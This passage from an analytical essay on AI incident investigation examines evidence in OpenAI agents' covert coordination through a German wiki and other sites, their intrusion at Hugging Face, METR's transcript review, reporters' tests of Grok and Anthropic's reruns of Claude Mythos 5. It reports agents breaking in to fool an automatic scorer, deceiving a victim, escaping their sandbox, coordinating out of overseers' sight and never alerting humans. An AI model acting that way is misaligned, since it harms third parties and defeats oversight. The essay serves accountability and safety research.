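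These visits are strong evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki, but weaker evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI, because employees would also have looked at the page if a customer had been misusing the company's models or if someone had sent them a link.

The last clue was that the agents, which had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped the day after the first visits. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had probably intervened. If the first visit had fallen on a random one of those 30 days, it would have been in the final two about one time in fifteen, so coincidence is unlikely but far from impossible. The agents might have finished the job or moved to another site. The second possibility has some support, because Slade Byrd later told Fortune that new finds pointed to agent activity both before and after the period in the original report.

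### The customer nobody could rule out

The researchers concluded that these appeared to be internal OpenAI agents, but they did not rule out that an outside customer was running OpenAI's models.

The possibility that the agents belonged to an OpenAI customer was a serious alternative because it accounts for nearly all the clues. A customer's agents might also have called themselves OpenAI researchers and worked from Azure. If OpenAI had noticed the misuse, its staff would have visited the wiki and closed the customer's account, and the posts would have stopped the next day. The five clues make a hoax look very unlikely, but they barely help distinguish OpenAI from its customers, and more clues of the same kind would not have helped much. The format of the tasks pointed more towards OpenAI, since timed rounds of obscure questions look like an exercise for training or testing a model, but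 other companies test models too. The researchers did not have payment records or internal run identifiers, either of which could have shown who ran the agents.

The report presents its account as a "best guess" and OpenAI's intervention as likely. The short description that the website supplies to search engines and social media leaves out this uncertainty and reads, "OpenAI noticed and said nothing." Many more people will have seen that line than the qualifications in the report.

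OpenAI removed most of the doubt on 5 September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints its statement, which refers to the "wiki incident" as one in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Like Anthropic's account of the false police tip, the admission was embarrassing and agreed with evidence that outsiders had already published. It also rested on records that the researchers could not see, so it added evidence that another web search would not have.

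OpenAI disputed a different claim, saying it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) had drawn on the new research and on people familiar with the matter, some of whom described resistance to a wider inquiry, including from legal advisers. OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known about the wiki or when it had learned of it. Satter reported that the company did not immediately reply when asked what it knew and why it had waited until after the Reuters story to discuss the incident publicly.

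The wiki case also shows why corroboration needs evidence with a separate origin. Dozens of articles repeated the story, but most relied on the same report or on Reuters, and some introduced mistakes. Ars Technica described the exercise as probably a test of the agents' hacking abilities, although the researchers had described web-lookup tasks. Two AI-generated entries in the OECD's incident monitor contain worse mistakes. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the incident to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. Someone searching the monitor for supporting evidence could wrongly conclude that OpenAI's agents had been taking over German wikis for three years.

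### More than ten other sites

Within hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

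Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. Three had posted theirs on social media and three shared them privately. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe three main ways of making a match:

- An identical string of data appeared on the German wiki and on another site at around the same time.
- The same username, or a very similar one, appeared on both.
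- Posts on both sites dealt with the same obscure question, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

These matches vary a lot in strength. Two people are very unlikely to produce the same long, random-looking string by chance, but they might well choose similar usernames. A question about cancer in Iowa could come from a student, but the match becomes convincing when the question appears in the same odd wording, in the same week, on a website about an unrelated topic.

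The traces appeared in unusual places, including a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 for a chemistry class, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported close to 30 agent edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on text-sharing sites. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. It showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, containing queries about FBI crime data.

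DeGraff counted at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim individually, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above ten, and most named the same core group of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt and the University of Toronto. Toronto said it was looking into the matter. Vanderbilt and the owners of the smaller sites did not reply.

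Many of the six groups of investigators started from the same German wiki data, so their findings are not six independent confirmations. The overlap between their lists is useful because it shows that different people could repeat the match. It is not separate evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, because a match only ties a new site to the wiki, and each finding relies on the same link from the wiki to OpenAI. Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

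OpenAI has done little to help. Its statement referred to "several internet sites" but did not name them, so it can't be used to confirm any particular find. Axios wrote that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki, which is slightly unfair given the mention of several sites. The company did not directly tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used, or whether it was contacting the owners. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

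On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also reported on agents that it attributed to OpenAI. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, the foundation said the agents had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky stresses that this was not a successful hack. Unlike the volunteers, Wikimedia runs the servers, so it could study traffic that never appears on a public page.

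### When anyone can edit the evidence

Fake posts imitating the agents appeared after the researchers published their report and data. This was almost inevitable, because the publication gave pranksters a complete list of names and phrases to copy, and many of the affected sites let anyone post. An AI agent unconnected to OpenAI could also pick up the names by reading about the case.

The fakes reduce the value of later finds but not of the original one, because the researchers had saved their copy before the publicity. A string that matched the German wiki was persuasive in August, when hardly anyone had seen it, but proves almost nothing in a post written on 10 September. Investigators therefore need to show that a post existed before 4 September, ideally with a copy saved by someone else. A wiki's edit history is usually good enough, because the software sets the date and ordinary visitors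 can't change it, although the site's operator could. If a text-sharing page displays no date, it may be impossible to tell whether it existed before 4 September.

Police sometimes keep a detail of a crime secret so that they can recognise a false confession. Open-source investigators could do the same by withholding a few of the agents' distinctive strings, but outsiders could then no longer check all the evidence or use it to search for more. Von Arx and colleagues released nearly everything, and volunteers found new sites within hours. That was probably the right choice for a first report, when so little was known, but it left no secret strings for testing whether later posts were genuine.

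A fake can also be mixed with genuine AI output. In June 2024 a post that appeared to expose a Russian propaganda account whose ChatGPT credits had run out spread quickly on X. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the error message in the post could not have come from the company's models. But the same account had used those models to write earlier posts, apparently to stir up controversy. Someone who correctly recognised the earlier posts as AI-generated might have trusted the error message as well. The public had to rely on OpenAI to distinguish the fake message from the genuine output.

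### Out of public view

An agent leaves public traces only when it writes something on a site that keeps and displays it. An agent that only reads pages, works inside a private account or breaks into a company's server will usually leave nothing for volunteers to find. Even on the open web, volunteers are more likely to find agents that have peculiar names or write on sites with long edit histories. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters. Her group's count of 23 is a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate the true number from it.

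Intent is even harder to verify. The researchers could read the agents' messages to one another but not their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces as it works, which OpenAI holds. A message asking for an answer shows that the agent wanted it, but not whether the agent understood that it was breaking a rule or whether its training had rewarded this behaviour. Willison wondered whether training had taught later agents which wiki to visit, and noted that only OpenAI could confirm it.

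Public traces are also limited as evidence for claims about people at the company. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up. It points out that neither OpenAI's technical report of 26 August nor its 31 August reply to a letter from members of Congress mentioned the wiki, although one question in the letter fairly clearly covered it. Willison thought a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was on public websites, but the posts had been up for more than two months before any outsider reported them, which weakens his objection. Visitor logs can show only that someone at OpenAI opened the pages in June. They can't show what that person told executives or why the company kept quiet. Answering those questions requires witnesses or internal documents.

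The researchers also could not tell which model had written the posts. Such information sometimes leaks by accident. In spring 2024, a chatbot of unknown origin called gpt2-chatbot appeared on a public site where people compare models. Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that an error message had exposed details of OpenAI's platform. Because the message came from the running service, it was much better evidence than the error message in the Russian troll hoax. It identified the company, but not which version of a model was answering.

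The wiki posts are vaguer, since a name like OAIResearchMar26 could refer to many models. The researchers thought the wiki agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, partly because the wiki agents had permission to read the web from the start. Determining whether the two groups ran on the same model would require OpenAI's records.

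## Logs of the victim and the developer: the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, left two large sets of records, one held by Hugging Face and the other by OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. For about a day, the two companies did not know they were investigating the same incident.

### The victim's records

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and attributes the whole campaign to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which came from many short-lived computing environments. It used the log to work out the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

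A later timeline from Hugging Face covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs the agent left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. These logs were the victim's most detailed evidence. They contain much more detail than a server's list of incoming requests, but the timeline covers only what Hugging Face managed to recover.

These records proved that an intrusion had happened and made it very likely that an AI system had carried it out, but they didn't identify the model or its operator. Hugging Face wrote that the attacker might have used a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, so comparing them could not have produced the right answer. The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately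 turned some safeguards off.

### How the companies found the link

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident as a worried customer. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company got in touch on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference.

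On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, but had not yet found any link to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face said it had also found the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

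The matching credentials were limited evidence that the two companies were investigating one incident. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where a second intruder could also have found them. OpenAI wrote only that the match made a single incident "possible". The shared storage account was better evidence, because two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to pick the same one. The server name pointed to OpenAI itself. OpenAI could then look for the attack in its agents' transcripts, which no outsider could have done.

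Hugging Face's evidence therefore contained a lead to OpenAI, although OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether anyone had recognised it before the two companies spoke. OpenAI had far more evidence, and had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. An outage in early July revealed that agents had taken control of an internal server, but OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI had kept much of the evidence, but the people responsible for detecting incidents didn't yet understand what it meant.

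OpenAI (2026) named itself on 21 July, in a statement that described its findings as preliminary. It said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on its own systems, but OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in only through its exchange with Hugging Face.

| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on Hugging Face's servers? | About 17,600 recovered actions, and the servers themselves | The agents' commands and the results they received |
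| Was the intruder an AI system? | Very likely, judging by the number and pattern of actions | Yes |
| Which model, and who ran it? | Unknown on 16 July | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own test |
| Why did it attack? | Little direct evidence | Reasoning text, which somebody has to interpret |
| What did the victim lose? | The best evidence | Only what the agents saw or copied |

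### Using one set of records to check the other

Comparing two sets of records can also reveal gaps in each. Suppose a victim's log contains 1,000 actions, a developer's transcripts contain 900, and 850 appear in both. The transcripts then contain 85% of the actions in the victim's log. If they contain the same share of all actions, the total is about 900 ÷ 0.85, or 1,059. The two sets together contain 1,050 different actions, so about nine are probably missing from both.

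Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if an action missing from one set is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other set. That assumption would be doubtful here, because Hugging Face's reconstruction came from the agent's logs, and a gap in those logs could leave the same action out of both sets. Still, an action found in only one set would be worth investigating, whatever the estimated total.

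The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from OpenAI's records, but they compared one detail with Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face had reported cutting off the intruder on 13 July, and METR found in the transcripts that the agents lost access at that time.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. Fortune reported that they could examine the period from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

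The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The question was reasonable because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to cheat. But it directed attention to the test, while the agreement excluded several questions about OpenAI.

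METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before. The Decoder reported that METR also wanted companies to log such incidents systematically. Its list of questions included whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. All three questions were outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI, as were the quality of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's response.

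The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and reassembling them left about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on the unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, but no cases in which an agent did so.

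METR concluded that OpenAI's models broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's first account, given on 21 July, that the models wanted solutions to the test. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30. The correction is plausible, but the counts are rough because METR had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

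### Was anything missing?

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the investigators could not tell what the search had missed. To test whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board, excluding files, and looked in the transcripts for the point where an agent had written each one. If that point was not there, at least one relevant transcript was missing.

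| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too little time and too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main types of message, but not how sophisticated the agents' coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including the earlier ones | How hundreds of agents divided up work, and in what order events occurred |

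Of the 100 messages in the first sample, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and found the writers of a quarter of them. Allowing for writers that the search had overlooked, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%, so most of the relevant activity was missing.

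The investigators could easily have published at that stage. On 3 August they had asked OpenAI for much broader data, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take much longer. After the investigators warned in their next draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited them back to examine a fuller set. This measured gap was probably harder to dismiss than a general complaint about access.

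OpenAI selected the new transcripts by a simple rule. It took the runs of both models from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location and the prefix agents put on their messages. Outsiders can understand this rule and think about what it would miss. With the fuller set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 newly sampled messages and identified the likely writer of six more. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, a slip that hardly affects the result.)

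METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over". If agents outside the collection had written 4.7% of the messages, a sample of 100 would still contain at most one of theirs about 5% of the time. METR also estimated that its transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the activity, but finding 93 messages out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

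A good result on this test can't rule out missing evidence elsewhere. The sample came from a list OpenAI supplied, and an agent that joined the attack without using the board would appear in neither the list nor the selected transcripts. The investigators found agents communicating by other routes, though apparently not much. METR also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the transcripts or the board more subtly than in the small falsifications it found.

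The new data changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures, so even an honest report based on the first two visits would have got an important part of the story wrong. A label that appeared throughout the messages had looked like the name of a phase in a joint project. On the third visit the investigators learned that it was the name of an agent that had issued about a tenth of all the board's work assignments while it was active. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit.

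The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. They checked the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, but the worst was nine hours off. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, which matched the reconstruction to within a few minutes.

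### Letting AI read the evidence

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", and Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators worried that relying on agents could weaken their work.

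The AI readers made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers were also credulous, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had plainly deceived Hugging Face, but the AI reader's write-up didn't make this clear. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

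The investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to work out what had happened, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR warned that reading about agents helping one another might make the model more inclined to protect those agents.

Some findings depend on the AI readers much more than others. A text search can count the transcripts that mention the message board, and anyone with the files can repeat it. A claim about motive depends on the reader's judgement. A claim that something never happened is the least reliable, because a reader that missed every example would give the same answer as one that had no examples to find. The finding that no agent alerted a human is therefore less certain than the finding that hundreds joined the attack.

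Human investigators can measure such errors by reading a random selection of transcripts themselves and comparing their answers with the model's, or by planting known examples and counting how many the model finds. Using a model from another developer would also help, since it would be less likely to share the blind spots of the model under investigation. All of this takes time, which the investigators lacked. They ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, and did not have time to use much of the analysis from three of them.

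Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked material containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, which it ran on its own computers. This also kept the evidence inside the company, which did not yet know who was behind the attack. If an OpenAI model had accepted the logs, Hugging Face would have sent them to the company responsible for the attack.

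METR ran into similar safeguards, and OpenAI switched them off. It also raised the limit on how fast the investigators' AI agents could read, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. Both decisions helped, but they also show how much control OpenAI had over the speed and method of the inquiry, as well as over the data.

### The case against the terms, and for accepting them

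Jackson and Ford praised OpenAI for allowing an outside investigation and the investigators for doing their best, but called the limits of the inquiry "terrifying". The company had decided who would investigate and what they would see. The investigators could not question or test the unreleased model, which was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. That is a decent safety measure, but it meant the investigators could only read records of what the model had done, not test how it would act under different instructions.

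OpenAI also controlled which parts of the evidence readers could see. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR clearly marked the paraphrases, but readers cannot check them against the original wording.

Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat who had led dozens of members of Congress in demanding information, told OpenAI on 2 September that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, and complained that the company had not released the logs. Publishing all of them would be unwise because they contain attack methods and other companies' secrets, so investigators should see them in confidence. The need for confidentiality doesn't justify letting the accused company choose the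 investigators.

In his follow-up letter, Rep. Greg Casar notes that OpenAI cited the METR and Redwood assessment, among other sources, in its reply to Congress. This gives the critics' argument some force, because a company can set narrow terms for an inquiry and then cite it when lawmakers ask broader questions. The assessment did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the company should have acted on the earlier alerts, so OpenAI could not answer either question by citing it.

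In a piece quoted by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". This is true of the transcripts but slightly overstated overall, since Hugging Face and the forensic specialists it hired needed nobody's permission to examine its own systems. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

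METR gave largely practical reasons for accepting the terms. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to punish a company for volunteering information. It also thought it was useful to involve outsiders early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and that the case set a good precedent. The investigators had no legal power to demand anything, so if they had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, including its first version of the motive.

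There is little sign that friendly relations made the investigators complacent about the incident. One of them called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. METR and Redwood both exist to study the dangers of AI, so a sceptic could suspect them of exaggerating as easily as of being lenient. Letting someone with different leanings read the transcripts would help address either suspicion.

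The two sides are closer than their argument suggests, and mainly disagree about whether accepting weak terms now makes stronger ones more likely later. Cotra herself wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering to share data or bring in investigators. OpenAI's two further invitations are evidence that a voluntary arrangement can improve under pressure, but its reply to Congress suggests that companies may treat such an arrangement as sufficient. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, which looks better as described.

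### OpenAI's report and CrowdStrike's role

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page one. OpenAI's report describes much that the outsiders had agreed not to cover, including the first signs of trouble in May, the alerts that staff failed to follow up, and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems until 19 July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

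Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work and METR relied on OpenAI's data. METR did not see the company's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. Readers depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of the events of May and June and of its response.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, might have filled that gap. OpenAI said in July that outside advisers including CrowdStrike were helping validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's own network, at Hugging Face and to other companies. This was a broader job than METR's and closer to a conventional forensic investigation. But OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", and in the United States, work that consultants do for a company's lawyers can often remain confidential.

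OpenAI wrote that its advisers had helped validate "key findings", but did not say which findings or whether CrowdStrike had disputed any. CrowdStrike has some reason to be careful because it has a reputation to protect, but readers can't assess its check without knowing what it covered. Although METR had less access, its findings are much easier to evaluate because it published its methods, errors and doubts at length.

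### The records worth keeping

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that AI developers and the companies that deploy agents keep certain records and make them available to investigators on request. They group the useful information into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

The activity logs were the best part of OpenAI's evidence. They included the agents' instructions, reasoning and actions. Without these, people outside OpenAI could have said little about the agents' motives. The logs' main defects were missing times and gaps. Some transcripts ended early, and when an agent's computing environment reset, the record of its latest work could disappear. METR estimated that resets had erased the record of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Copying each action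 and its time to a separate system as it happens would prevent most of these losses.

OpenAI shared much less about the system itself, and it redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. But it kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigator with more authority could still test it. Such testing matters because a transcript shows only what a model did under one set of conditions.

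Tool logs should record which agent used each tool and who authorized it. Before July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one login to the internal software store where they left their messages, so the login did not identify which agent had acted. Separate logins would have reduced the need to search huge transcripts to find which agent wrote a message.

Companies also have to keep these records for long enough. After the outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected server offline and preserved its storage, which protected evidence that a hurried clean-up might have destroyed. Its agents had left their first message for one another on 12 May, 69 days before the company connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had deleted such records after 30 days, the earliest ones would have been gone before anyone knew to look for them.

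## Testing the AI system again

An investigator who cannot get the logs can often still use the system. They can run a controlled experiment by giving it the same or similar inputs and observing what it does. This can show whether the system is able to do what someone alleges, how often it does so, and which condition causes the behaviour. One run that produces the behaviour is enough to show ability, but estimating a rate takes many runs, and the investigator also has to count those in which the behaviour did not occur. To find the condition, the investigator changes one thing at a time and compares the rates.

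### How many clean runs are enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour each time. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs. By the same formula as for sampling records, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs, 1 − 0.999ⁿ, reaches 95% when

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

| Runs, all clean | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time |
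|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 26% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

A few clean tests are therefore weak evidence against an accusation. If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 runs, as alleged, 100 clean runs should lower that estimate only to about 47.5%.

Developers run their systems far more often than most testers can. METR reports that OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face intrusion launched tens of thousands of agents, and that a single agent set up the agents' main message board. If an agent takes an action once in 10,000 runs, the chance of it happening at least once is 86% in 20,000 runs but only 1% in a tester's 100 runs. The gap is wider for long tasks. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into real companies each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Repeating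 even the shortest one 3,000 times would take about 30,000 hours of computing.

### The checks on Grok

Frequent behaviour is much easier to test. On 14 January 2026, Elon Musk's social media company X announced restrictions to stop its chatbot Grok from undressing real people in images, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Grok had been mass-producing such images of women, and some of children. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

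The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a longer version of the same story, describes the test. The six men and three women, in the US and Britain, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate |
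|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first batch, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose to embarrass him, and Grok complied.

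The second batch is better evidence because the first began on the day of the announcement, when some of the changes might not have taken effect yet. The lower rate in the second batch is weak evidence of improvement. A difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and the prompts in the two batches may not have been equally demanding.

The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined. The comparison was useful because it showed that a chatbot could recognise and refuse these requests. The story doesn't give the number of attempts on each rival, so they may sometimes comply too.

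X and xAI, the company that makes Grok, did not answer detailed questions. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" without disputing any particular image or count. The story quotes several of the prompts, so other people could try them.

How much the test refuted depends on what X had promised. X had announced a block on sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X, and further restrictions in unspecified places where such content is illegal. The Irish Examiner reported that the public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, but that the chatbot still made them on request. X may therefore have kept its narrower promise, even though the broader impression that Grok had stopped undressing people was false. LBC noted that the announcement did not make clear whether people could still make such images in the standalone Grok Imagine app and share them on X. Guardian reporters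 found that the app still responded to such requests. When they asked it to put real women in bikinis, it made short videos of the women undressing. LBC gives no count of attempts, so this shows that the app could make such videos but not how often it did.

The Reuters test also did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. The reporters had not asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which US laws on AI-generated abuse images might cover. James Broomhall, a lawyer at Grosvenor Law, said xAI might face criminal liability in Britain if someone proved that it had deliberately set up the chatbot to make such images. Testers could not prove that by sending more prompts, though internal documents might show it.

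### Changing one thing at a time

Finding the cause of a behaviour takes a more careful experiment. The best example comes from an accused company, Anthropic, which re-ran its models from chosen points in the transcripts of the models' break-ins. The researchers edited what the model had just seen at that point and let it continue many times. Another AI model then judged whether each continuation still included the harmful action.

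The researchers used this method to test the company's first explanation, that Claude Mythos 5 had published its malicious software package because it believed the internet was simulated. If that belief was the cause, a model that no longer held it should have stopped the attack. They went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and added signs that the network was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

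Only a blunt statement that the server was live on the public internet worked. After that, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects the model kept going partly because of what it had already been doing.

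*Model Incrimination* recommends the same general approach of reading a model's reasoning for possible motives, then changing the model's surroundings to test them. The researchers practised on six artificial settings in which models behaved badly. Since they have no known correct answer about a model's motives to check against, they look for several independent experiments that agree. These tests matter because a harmful action can have an innocent cause, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. In the Mythos 5 case, however, the experiments weakened the benign explanation.

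These results are less certain than they look from the percentages. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the responses from the websites and servers. The researchers could not check every judgement by the AI grader. A model that starts halfway through an attack may also continue mainly because the attack is already under way. Finally, Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models, although it published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

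### Why a repeat test can mislead

Missing context can seriously distort a retest. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. An investigator who had these results but not the long history before them could easily have concluded that Mythos 5 had no trouble recognising the real internet. Tools matter too, because a chatbot without a browser or a password can't repeat what an agent did with both.

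The tester may also be using a different system from the one involved in the incident. A provider can update a model without notice. It can also route requests to different models without telling users, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn. Reuters asked X and xAI what they had changed between the two batches of tests and got no answer, so even a much larger fall in the rate would have been hard to interpret. Sometimes the system is no longer available to test, as with the model that OpenAI sealed after the intrusion.

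Asking a chatbot for forbidden material may also breach its terms of service, and a company that dislikes the results can close the tester's account. The law can be a more serious obstacle. People who create nonconsensual sexualised images in Britain can face prosecution, which is partly why it was sensible for the reporters to use their own photos. Testing whether Grok still made sexualised images of children would have been far harder to do lawfully.

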